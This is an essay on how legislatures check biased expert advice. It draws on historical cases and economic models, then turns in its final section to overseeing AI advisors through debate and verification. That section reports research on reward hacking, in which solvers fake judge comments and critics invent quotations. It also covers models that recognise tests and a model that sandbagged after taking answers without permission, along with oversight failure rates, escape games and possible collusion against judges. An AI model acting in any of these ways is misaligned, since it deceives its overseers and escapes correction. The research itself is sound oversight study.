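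| Patriot missile, 1991–92 | The Army and the manufacturer | Whether records supported the Army's claims | Claims with little or no evidence behind them | 14 months from the President's claim to the hearing | The Army lowered its figures |
| After OTA closed, 1995–2026 | Agencies and companies | A range of technologies, in 16 GAO assessments by early 2020 | Nothing comparable to the Patriot audit | A year or more for the first | There is little sign of it |

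In almost every case, the people with a stake in the answer also held most of the data. Outsiders did best when they could see how those people had reached their conclusions. GAO compared the Army's spreadsheet with the notes behind it, without having to find out how many Scuds the Patriots had hit. Lewis's group compared the reactor study's claims with the study's own numbers, without having to find out how likely a core melt was.

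These checks mostly exposed overconfidence and missing evidence, and rarely showed that an expert's interests had caused either. Nobody established that Kehoe's salary shaped his view of lead, or that the Army's scorers meant to mislead Congress. Legislators usually don't need to know why an expert made an unsupported claim, because it deserves little weight regardless.

The checks changed what experts were willing to say more often than they changed votes. Some came too late to affect the vote, and most members of Congress had already taken a side on the Star Wars missile defense program. The longitude prize was different because Parliament had agreed in advance to base its decision on a result, though the commissioners still refused to pay in full.

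Eight cases that differ in so many ways are too few to show which kind of check works best. Economists have studied the same problem with mathematical models, which predict when each kind should work.

### Talk that nobody can verify

Sometimes a legislature has only an expert's word to go on. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a decision-maker can still learn in that case. In their model, the expert knows a number $t$, and the decision-maker has to choose an action $a$ without knowing $t$. For example, $t$ could be the amount Congress ought to spend on a missile defense, on a scale from 0 to 1.

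In the standard version, which Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, sets out, every value of $t$ is equally likely. Each side loses more the further the action is from the one it wants:

$$\text{decision-maker's loss} = (a-t)^2 \qquad \text{expert's loss} = (a-t-b)^2$$

The bias, $b$, is how much more than the right amount, $t$, the expert wants Congress to spend, and both sides know $b$. If Congress accepted the expert's number, the expert would add $b$ to $t$. Congress would then learn to subtract $b$, the expert would add $2b$ to make up for that, and so on. Congress therefore can't believe an exact number, but it can believe a vaguer statement that $t$ is low, medium or high.

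The boundaries between these ranges have to be in the right places. When Congress hears a range, its best choice is the middle of it. An expert whose $t$ is exactly on a boundary must have no preference between the messages on either side, so the amount that this expert wants, $t+b$, must be halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each range is longer than the one below it by $4b$. If there are $N$ ranges, the lowest has length

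$$\frac{1}{N} - 2(N-1)b$$

This must be positive, so the number of messages $N$ must satisfy $2N(N-1)b < 1$.

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for $N=3$ and 1.2 for $N=4$, so the expert can send at most three different messages. The ranges have lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53.

| Message | Range of $t$ | What Congress spends |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
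| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The "high" message covers more than half of the scale, so an expert who wants more spending is least informative when the need for spending is greatest. If the bias is 0.25 or more, the expert cannot credibly send even two different messages. Congress then learns nothing, even though the two sides partly agree, since both want to spend more when $t$ is higher.

Many experts with a stake in a decision want the same outcome whatever the facts are. A contractor, for example, may want Congress to buy its missile however well it works. Sobel points out that the contractor's unverifiable claims then convey no information, because it would say whatever sells the missile.

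Unlike Crawford and Sobel's expert, the Safeguard witnesses gave single numbers, such as 5 and 25 percent. The model still suggests that a senator who couldn't check the calculations could reasonably have taken 5 percent to mean "badly exposed" and 25 percent to mean "less badly exposed," but should not have relied on either figure.

In another possible outcome of the model, the decision-maker ignores the expert, who then has no reason to choose words carefully. Economists call this *babbling*. Experts' opinions of the audit of the Safeguard witnesses came close to babbling, because they revealed little except which side each expert was on.

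Experts lose from this distrust too. With three messages, Congress's average squared error in the example is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 without advice. The expert's average loss is about 0.018, but it would be only $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ if Congress could verify $t$ and always chose correctly. An expert with a small bias should therefore welcome a check on the facts, at least before knowing the result.

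Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel applied this kind of model to Congress in the late 1980s. Committee members will put less work into learning a subject if the full chamber is going to rewrite their bill. The chamber can reward them by agreeing to vote on the bill without amendments, which lets them keep some of what they want. In the example, a chamber that let a fully informed expert choose would always spend 0.05 too much. Its squared error would be 0.0025, less than a sixth of the squared error it gets from vague advice. Once the bias passes about 0.29, the chamber would do better to guess than to let the expert choose.

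That may explain why legislatures give so much power to specialized committees, but the committee has to make the effort to learn the subject. Deferring to the Senate Armed Services Committee after its one-sided hearings of 1968 would have rewarded members for knowledge they had not tried to get. Gilligan and Krehbiel also found that a committee with members on both sides of the chamber's view could be more informative. OTA's evenly split board followed a similar idea, although it oversaw studies rather than writing bills.

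### Evidence that an expert can hide but not forge

An expert who has to produce evidence is much easier to deal with. Suppose a missile might stop 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of warheads, with each rate equally likely. The manufacturer wants Congress to believe the rate is as high as possible, and it has accurate test records that it can show or withhold.

If Congress drew no conclusion from silence, it would guess the average, 50 percent, so a manufacturer with a rate of 60 or more would show its records. Congress could then work out that a silent manufacturer has a rate of 0, 20 or 40, which averages 20, so a manufacturer with 40 would show its records too. That would leave 0 and 20, which average 10, so a manufacturer with 20 would also show its records. Congress could then take continued silence to mean that the missile stops nothing.

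In symbols, the manufacturer proves that its true rate $q$ is somewhere in a set $M$, and the skeptical listener acts as if $q$ were the worst value in it:

$$a = \min M$$

The manufacturer then does best by proving the exact rate. Sobel notes that this result depends on what the manufacturer is able to prove. It holds if the manufacturer can prove that the rate is *at least* 60 percent, but not if it can prove only that the rate is *at most* 60 percent, because a manufacturer rarely wants to prove that.

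Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this skepticism is enough. The listener has to know what the expert wants and understand the subject well enough to notice what is missing. Such a listener may not need a second expert, but consulting several may not protect a listener who is less sophisticated or less well informed.

Competition between experts can still protect a legislator who does not ask why someone kept quiet, if the experts' interests are opposed strongly enough. Whatever the facts are, one side will gain by showing them, so the legislator can make good decisions as long as each side holds the evidence that would help it. When interests are less opposed, the legislator generally needs both competition and skepticism.

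The leaded gasoline hearings partly fit the theory, because Muskie's questions and Patterson's testimony revealed evidence that Kehoe had left out. On Safeguard, the two sides were opposed enough, but competition between them could not reveal the number of interceptors, because it was secret and critics outside the government could not get it.

Silence is also weaker evidence if the expert might have nothing to show. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, note that an expert with bad results can then pretend to have none. Suppose that $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and that the manufacturer has records with probability $p$. It will hide any result below a cutoff $x$, which is also what Congress will guess when it hears nothing. That guess is an average over manufacturers with no records and those hiding bad ones:

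$$x = \frac{(1-p)\times\frac{1}{2} + px\times\frac{x}{2}}{(1-p)+px}$$

If there is a 50 percent chance that records exist, $x$ is about 0.41, so a manufacturer with records will hide any success rate below 41 percent. If the chance rises to 90 percent, it will still hide rates below 24 percent. The cutoff falls to zero only when Congress is certain that records exist.

Because most Patriot units had no data recorders, Congress could not infer from a missing record that a Patriot had failed to hit its target. Secrecy also weakens this kind of inference, as with the three Star Wars chapters that the Pentagon withheld. A legislature can infer more from missing evidence if it requires experts to keep records and gives its auditors access to secret ones.

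Adding witnesses can still backfire. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) find that when disclosing information is burdensome, each expert discloses less if others are also speaking, and the listener can end up worse off even if the experts' interests are opposed. When hiding information is burdensome, adding witnesses leads each of them to disclose more. Congress can make hiding information burdensome by requiring documents and penalizing people who withhold them. Long, expensive hearings instead make it burdensome to speak.

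### A second expert with the opposite bias

In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision-maker advised in turn by two biased experts who have no verifiable evidence. Consulting both experts rather than one always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but never helps if they are biased in the same direction.

The next example shows why. The right level of spending is 0.60, but the builder of a missile wants 0.65 and a critic wants 0.55. The builder proposes a number first. Congress accepts it unless the critic then proposes one at least 0.10 lower, in which case Congress accepts the critic's.

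If the builder truthfully says 0.60, the critic would prefer 0.55, but the rule ignores such a small change. The critic may name 0.50 but gains nothing by it, because 0.50 is as far from 0.55 as 0.60 is. If the builder exaggerates and says 0.65, the critic can answer 0.55 and get exactly the level it prefers, which leaves the builder worse off than if it had told the truth.

Congress gets the right number without knowing anything about missiles. It ignores small objections because they might be self-serving, and accepts a large one because the critic would have no reason to make it if the builder had been honest.

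The rule fails near the bottom of the scale. If the right level is 0.02, the builder can say 0.07, and the critic cannot name a number 0.10 lower because the scale stops at 0. Krishna and Morgan prove that one round of advice can never reveal everything, but that a longer debate with rebuttals sometimes can.

Several of the cases fit this result. Congress learned very little from Raytheon's support for the Army's Patriot figures, while Udall learned more from the criticisms that Loewenstein and von Hippel both signed. The Senate in 1969 and the Bundestag in 1982 also found the right kind of opponents, but gave them too little chance to rebut each other.

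Other models lead to different advice. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a second expert can help even when they are as biased as the first or more so, and that a decision-maker would prefer two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones. The rule against consulting like-minded experts therefore depends on how the experts give their advice, and a legislature should be careful about treating it as universal.

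### Paid advocates and neutral investigators

All of these experts start out knowing the answer. In 1966 the larger problem was that few people had looked into whether lead was doing harm. In 1999 Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked how a decision-maker could pay people to look for answers. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates their model.

The decision-maker can adopt policy A, adopt an opposing policy B, or leave things as they are. If there is evidence for only one policy, the decision-maker adopts it. Evidence for both cancels out, and nothing changes, just as when there is no evidence. Looking for evidence on one side takes an investigator $K$ in effort and succeeds with probability $x$. No court could verify effort or the quality of evidence, so a contract can only base pay on what the decision-maker decides.

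Suppose that $x$ is 0.4 and that a single neutral investigator earns a reward $w$ if either policy wins. Investigating one side gives a 40 percent chance of the reward. Investigating both gives a 48 percent chance ($2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6$), because the second search might turn up evidence that cancels the first. The second search takes as much effort as the first but adds only 8 percentage points. The reward has to be $K/0.08$, or $12.5K$, to make the second search worthwhile, and the decision-maker pays $6K$ on average.

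Two advocates are cheaper. Each gets paid only if their own policy wins, which has a 24 percent chance of happening if both investigate. A reward of $K/0.24$, or about $4.2K$, is enough for each, and the average payment to both together is $2K$, exactly what their effort cost. In general, the rewards needed are

$$w_{\text{neutral}} = \frac{K}{x(1-2x)} \qquad w_{\text{advocate}} = \frac{K}{x(1-x)}$$

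As $x$ approaches one half, the reward needed to motivate the neutral investigator grows without limit. Beyond that point no such reward works, because a second search is more likely to undo the result of the first than to add to it.

The eight cases offer little direct evidence on Dewatripont and Tirole's mechanism, in which opposing experts are paid according to which side wins. No legislature in these cases paid experts that way, and voters might well see such payments as bribes. The Bundestag's counter-study looks most like the mechanism, but both teams got paid regardless of how the Bundestag voted, and Benecke's group already had its own reasons to look for faults.

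Neutral investigators also did better than the model predicts. Lewis's group reported errors in both directions, although in the model a single investigator has little reason to look for findings that offset each other. But the group's members were not rewarded for changing policy. Experts may care about their reputations, and OTA's staff also needed both parties to keep funding the office.

Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, lists hidden evidence, distortion and duplicated research among the drawbacks of relying on advocates. He also shows that advocacy can fail completely when a decision needs two pieces of evidence together. Suppose a legislature will change policy only if both pieces support the same alternative, and it assigns each of two opposing advocates to research one piece. Neither can win without the other's help, so neither does the research.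 The Safeguard debate had a milder version of this problem, since each side concentrated on a different half of what the Senate needed to know.

Stephenson compares advocacy with a tournament, in which each contestant designs a solution and the best one wins. The organizer does not have to list the possible answers beforehand. The longitude prize shared that advantage, although its contestants had to meet a fixed standard rather than beat each other.

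If two advocates search over a long period, an early discovery by one can discourage the other from continuing. Beniers and colleagues find that it is cheaper to have one advocate search first and the other respond, because the second advocate's pay can then depend on what the first found. But the decision then takes longer or rests on less research, so a counter-study needs its own time in the schedule.

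Most witnesses at a hearing get no reward from the legislature and testify because they already care about the outcome. For experts like these, Kartik and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Dewatripont and Tirole: one well-prepared expert can be more useful than several who know less, even if the others have opposing interests. An expert does research hoping to find favorable evidence that will correct the listener's low opinion. If other experts are also reporting, their evidence will on average correct some of that opinion anyway, so each expert has less to gain from doing the work.

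The Safeguard dispute looks different, because Wohlstetter and Rathjens kept returning to their calculations to answer each other. But they had professional reputations to defend, which the model leaves out, and nobody knows how much work either would have done without an opponent.

### What the models take for granted

In the main versions of these models, the decision-maker knows how biased each expert is, but legislators often know only the direction of the bias. In the example with the builder and the critic, suppose the critic wants spending to be 0.15 below the right level, while Congress still thinks the critic wants it only 0.05 below. The builder truthfully says 0.60, and the critic answers 0.45. Congress concludes from such a large objection that the builder exaggerated, and it accepts the critic's wrong number.

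Thordal-Le Quement studies a listener who cannot tell biased experts from unbiased ones and must spend resources to consult each. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones so that the listener will stop asking. As a result, the listener can be worse off with more experts available, with more trustworthy ones, or when consulting them takes fewer resources. Goldman's advice to look at experts' interests is therefore harder to use than it seems. Kehoe's funding was public, but a senator could not have worked out from it how far to adjust Kehoe's estimates.

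Milgrom and Roberts's result also requires a listener who can understand the evidence once someone produces it. A layperson could understand the notes behind the Army's spreadsheet, but both sides could show Postol's videotapes to Congress without settling whether a bright dot was a warhead. More evidence of that kind does not help a lay decision-maker much unless someone turns it into a claim that a layperson can check.

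The most serious difference is that the experts in the models of talk and disclosure usually know the truth, or at least have sound evidence about it, while many of the real experts had neither. Nobody knew how many Minutemen would survive, and Rasmussen's team was not hiding a better estimate. Two experts with opposite biases can keep each other honest about what they know, but both may still be far too confident. Philip Morse's experience of wartime predictions that were wrong by a factor of ten is a better guide to that problem than any of the four results. So Lewis's group was probably right to concentrate on the margins of error and decline to give a new number.

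### Bias that nobody exposed

The eight cases are a poor sample of technical advice because they left good records only when someone objected, a committee held hearings, or an agency wrote a report. If biased advice persuaded everyone and nobody checked it, there would be no dispute to study. Counting such advice as sound would repeat the mistake in the Army's damage survey, which treated a warhead as destroyed unless someone had found damage from it.

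Historians can learn from the cases how biased advice was exposed, but not what fraction of it legislatures catch. If legislators received 100 pieces of badly biased advice and checks exposed 10 of them, a historian who found only those 10 would conclude that the checks worked every time.

The sample also overrepresents disputes with experts on both sides. When one industry or agency employs nearly everyone who knows a subject, there may be no one like Rathjens or Patterson to object. The sample may therefore make opposing witnesses seem easier to find than they usually are.

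Successful checks can be missing from the record too. If a manufacturer expects Congress to treat silence as bad news, it will show its records, and there will be no concealment to expose. Doctors agreed on guidelines for breast x-rays when a science court was only a possibility. A year without scandals might therefore mean that a check is working very well or not at all.

A legislature could learn more by choosing some advice at random and checking it even if nobody has complained. It could also have two teams check the same report separately. Suppose that one team finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 4 of these are the same. The second team has found a third of the first team's errors. If it found a third of all the errors, there were about

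$$\frac{12 \times 10}{4} = 30$$

errors in the report. The teams found 18 different ones between them, so about 12 remain. The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every error was equally easy to find. If both teams overlooked the same difficult errors, which is likely when they have similar training, the real number will be higher.

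## What carries over to AI advisors that know more than their overseers

A legislator who asks an AI system whether a reactor design is safe is in much the same position as Representative Udall was with the reactor study in 1976. The answer may depend on calculations that the legislator can't follow. The company that built the system may also have unintentionally trained it to give answers that people approve of instead of true ones.

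Udall could at least turn to physicists who understood the calculations. If AI systems come to know more than any human expert, no group like Harold Lewis's will be able to review their advice unaided. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways for a weaker overseer to supervise a more capable system. Of the checks that legislatures have tried, these researchers have tested the use of opposing experts the most.

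### Debate between two AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge who knows less than they do. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as a scheme for safely getting advice from highly capable AI. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum contest. The judge picks the system that gave the most useful true information.

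Suppose two AI systems argue before a judge about where a traveler should go on vacation. One recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears most of the arguments about either place, but if both systems chose their strongest replies, the judge only has to assess the last point.

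Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For some questions this is provably true. Suppose a system called Alice says there are 78,498 primes below a million. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a million. Alice must also say how many primes are below 500,000. If the total is wrong, Alice's count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice must then split that half the same way. Because $2^{20}$ is just over a million, 20 rounds leave a single number, which the judge tests.

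By the same reasoning, perfect debaters could lead a judge who can do only short calculations to the right answer on any question in PSPACE, which is roughly the class of questions a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, even if it needed an extremely long time. With only one debater, the same judge could confirm only answers that come with a short proof.

Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy, since real debaters won't be perfect. Bob can always tell which half is wrong in the example, but in a messier argument he may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to show the judge where the reasoning fails. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes this as the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, which are so long and complicated that an honest debater has no short rebuttal.

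The debaters also need some evidence that they cannot fake. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. In their small experiment, two programs looked at a handwritten digit and took turns showing single pixels from it to a third program, the judge. They could choose misleading pixels but not invent any. The judge identified 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels and 88.9 percent from six that the debaters had chosen.

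### Experiments with human judges

Researchers test whether the opponent matters by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. In most of these tests, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Muskie's questioning of Kehoe was a kind of consultancy until Patterson testified.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about stories they could not read. They were right 84 percent of the time after watching two people debate and 74 percent after consulting a single person. With AI advisers, they were right 78 percent of the time after debates and 80 percent after consultations, too close to tell apart, partly because the AI systems of the time argued badly for wrong answers. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between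 stronger AI systems helped weaker judges who couldn't see the story. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that year that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text.

Judges in later experiments started with opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about Covid-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after consultancies. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

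In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 507 people. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Each person chose the statement they thought was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words, and the person chose again.

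| What the participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Judged a debate alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Judged a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Judged debates, then voted as a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with confident people's votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from judging a debate alone and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks, because the people who judged debates happened to start ten points lower and had more room to improve. Their final score of 58 percent is also much too low to rely on when deciding about a reactor.

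Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy, though. Judgments made with at least 85 percent confidence after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, but they were only about a quarter of all judgments. Discussing the debate in a group afterward did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them. The questions also tested knowledge of facts, not the ability to follow a long chain of reasoning like the one behind a reactor estimate.

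### Experiments with weaker AI judges

An AI system gives too many answers during training for people to judge them all, so developers often have another AI do it. In the same study, debates made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. Accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be chance. The title's claim that weaker models do not correct their judgments is therefore too broad. Most of these judges also had little to gain from the debates, because their training had probably covered many of the facts.

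*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge a stronger AI's solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. The critic agreed or disagreed with each solution. For comparison, the solver defended its answer alone. In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that weighted right and wrong solutions equally, and the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

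In those two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts by one of these judges and found that it had checked the solution in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic and in 16 to 31 percent with one. With a critic, it mostly summarized what the critic had said. Anyone planning to use an AI critic could first test for both problems on questions with known answers. In these experiments, a single written objection was as useful as a full exchange with rebuttals.

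Elasky and colleagues studied the judge's verdicts but did not use them to train anything. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a judge's verdicts to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. A model trained this way can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called *reward hacking*. The team used mathematics problems so that they could compare the judge's scores with the true answers.

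Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of the solver's responses included comments that pretended to come from the judge or a critic. When the researchers trained a critic alongside the solver, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the researchers scored it with the true answers. The critic therefore recovered

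$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 0.45$$

or 45 percent of what the weaker judge had cost. The more useful result is that accuracy then stayed near its peak, because without true answers nobody would know when to stop training.

The critics learned to cheat as well. In early trials they wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, perhaps because nobody had trained their critics to win. A program that searches the solution for each quotation would be a much simpler remedy for fake ones, because this support check needs no mathematics.

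The judge and the solver in that experiment were not very far apart in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the gap grows. They rated AI models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-400/400}} \approx 0.91$$

or about 91 percent. They then had models play four games in which one side tries to outwit an overseer. From the results, they calculated how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher.

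| Game | Overseer's success rate |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden culprit in a group conversation (Mafia) | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw that another AI has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate appears to do far better than the other methods, but a judge could score 50 percent by guessing. These figures already include the option of overseeing in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so five stages with a 90 percent success rate each would all succeed only 59 percent of the time. The success rates fall further as the gap between overseer and advisor widens.

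One encouraging result was that more capable models were better at judging debates but not noticeably better at fooling the judge. However, the researchers had only told the models to be deceptive, and a model that had learned deception in training might be better at it. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Verifying an answer without knowing how the AI produced it

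An overseer may not need to follow an AI's reasoning if the answer can be tested. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when a person can test an answer by checking small pieces of it. The AI must not be able to change the claim or the records during the review. Each check needs a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the AI responds. The person must also do the checks correctly often enough, and have the time and energy to do as many as are needed.

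Their example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two places at once, and checks some of them at random. Suppose there are 100 requirements, one of them fails, and the organizer does 90 percent of checks correctly. Each check then has a 0.9 percent chance of finding the conflict. To reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5 percent, the organizer needs $n$ checks, where

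$$0.991^n \le 0.05$$

This takes 332 checks, so it would be quicker to go through the whole list three times.

Other answers are much easier to test. If the AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers, a person can skip redoing the multiplication and apply a quick random test that a wrong result fails at least half the time. After five tests done correctly, a wrong result has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing them all. This works because one wrong number in the product affects many of the possible tests, whereas a single conflict in the schedule affects only one requirement. The reactor study was even harder to check than the schedule, because nobody had a complete list of the ways a reactor could fail.

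Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on people, but they simulated something similar by having a weaker AI question a stronger one that was told to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions. The weaker model accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases, and in 18 of 198 when the stronger model was also told that it faced a smaller one. On a harder exam, with a stronger model trying to answer correctly, the same weaker model accepted 32 percent of wrong first answers and 25 percent of right ones. Its approval there was no evidence that an answer was right, presumably because it couldn't check the answers. Unlike the organizer, the weaker model chose its own questions, which were not guaranteed to expose a mistake.

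### The old checks with new advisers

**Opposing experts** are useful if they want different outcomes, know enough to find each other's mistakes, and can show the judge some evidence. AI systems meet the first condition better than most witnesses do, because a developer can reward one system for defending an answer and another for attacking it. Senators in 1969 had to take whatever opponents they could find. Elasky and colleagues found that the attacking system does not always have the knowledge to find mistakes. A legislator would also want to know who trained both systems, because a company could give them opposite tasks and still leave them with the same blind spots about its products.

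A **support check** needs a source that the advisor did not create and that someone else can read. An AI that cites a law, a data set or a test record meets this condition, even if people can't follow the rest of its reasoning. Other AI systems could do most of the reading, with people checking a sample.

The check doesn't work when the AI relies on something it learned in training and cannot cite, and its written reasoning is a poor substitute for a source. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, note that models can act on beliefs they never write down and that their written reasoning often fails to explain what they did. GAO could compare the Army's spreadsheet with notes made during the original phone calls, but reasoning that an AI writes for a reader may be more like the spreadsheet than like a record made at the time.

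Parliament's **outcome test** for longitude needed a result that came reasonably soon, that others could measure, and that would not cause a disaster if it was bad. Much of what AI systems produce meets these conditions. A program passes or fails its tests, a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs) can reject a bad step, and legislators could ask for forecasts that come due in a month. But legislators can't use an outcome test to check advice about whether missiles would survive a nuclear war, whether it comes from Wohlstetter or an AI, because they can't observe the result without a war.

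**Counter-studies** become much cheaper with AI, which could redo many analyses overnight. A legislature would then have time to find out why two studies disagreed, which the Bundestag's commission did not. The second study still needs its own data and methods. A legislature that used one copy of an AI to check another would repeat the mistake of Benecke's group, which borrowed its opponents' computer model.

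**Permanent staff** need expertise and some protection from the people they disappoint. An AI can supply a lot of expertise and would answer members much faster than OTA did, but it can't protect the staff's independence, because its developer can change or withdraw it. Staff would have to notice when a new version replaced the one they had tested, since the old version's good record may not apply to it. They would also need to keep test questions secret and decide which advice to check. The people doing these jobs must answer to the legislature, but they don't necessarily need to know more than the AI.

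### What is harder with AI advisers

Legislators could easily mistake copies of one AI for a panel of experts. If the copies always make the same mistakes, their agreement, like that of Goldman's disciples, is no stronger evidence than the advice of a single copy.

Carro and colleagues saw a related problem when panels of AI judges discussed a debate. In three-judge panels that used only Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer 25.8 percent of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer 17.7 percent of the time. In panels that mixed models, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 18.7 percent of the time and switched to the right answer 25.8 percent. The researchers had also given the judges on the mixed panels different personalities, so the benefit may not have come only from mixing models.

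Reputation and punishment may also have less effect on an AI advisor. Rathjens and Wohlstetter put their professional reputations at risk when they testified to the Senate, and a witness who lies to Congress can go to prison. An AI has no career of its own. Its developer can be fined or lose customers, which gives the company a reason to test its product but does not directly deter the AI. The closest thing to a penalty for the AI itself is a low score in training.

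Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that training on such scores can teach a model the wrong lesson. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers want or whatever it thinks the *grader*, the automated process that scores it, will reward. Normally the two are impossible to tell apart, because the grader rewards what the developers want. So the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on fake documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

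Both copies then had to choose between finishing a programming task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. So the effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, though it did not grow on every task tested.

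A model that optimizes only for approval might give excellent advice as long as it predicted that a competent grader would check it. Bimber argued that OTA stayed neutral because both parties had power over its budget. That incentive lasted as long as the office did, but the model has no such incentive to be honest when nobody is checking, or when it predicts that the grader will miss a mistake. Legislators most need advice on questions they can't check, and such a model would be least reliable on those questions.

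### What is easier

Muskie could question Kehoe for one morning, and Kehoe remembered everything he had already said. An overseer can ask an AI the same question a thousand times, changing one assumption at a time, and start each session with a copy that has no memory of the others. If two copies give different estimates, the overseer can ask each to redo its estimate using the other's assumptions, as senators could have asked Wohlstetter and Rathjens to do. Contradictions between copies are good evidence that something is wrong. Consistent answers are only weak evidence that the AI is right, because copies of one model might well arrive at the same false story independently, even though they can't coordinate one.

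Overseers can also mix in questions whose answers they already know. If an AI misleads people on 10 percent of questions, the chance that it answers 30 hidden test questions honestly is

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

so the test would catch it about 96 percent of the time. No congressional committee could have given Kehoe 30 secret test questions.

The calculation assumes that the AI can't tell the test questions from real ones. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models recognizing a test and choosing the answer they think the evaluators want. They also cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." An AI that misleads people only when the true answer is unknown would pass every test of this kind.

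That is why Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the models instead of stating them in the question. Nobody could run the same test on a human expert, because it would require making two copies of Kehoe, convincing one that the lead industry wanted bad news, and comparing their testimony. With an AI adviser, the test is a practical way to measure how much the advice depends on whom the adviser is trying to please. But only the developer, or someone else with access to the model's inner workings, can run it, so a legislature would need the power to demand that access.

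### Will these methods keep working?

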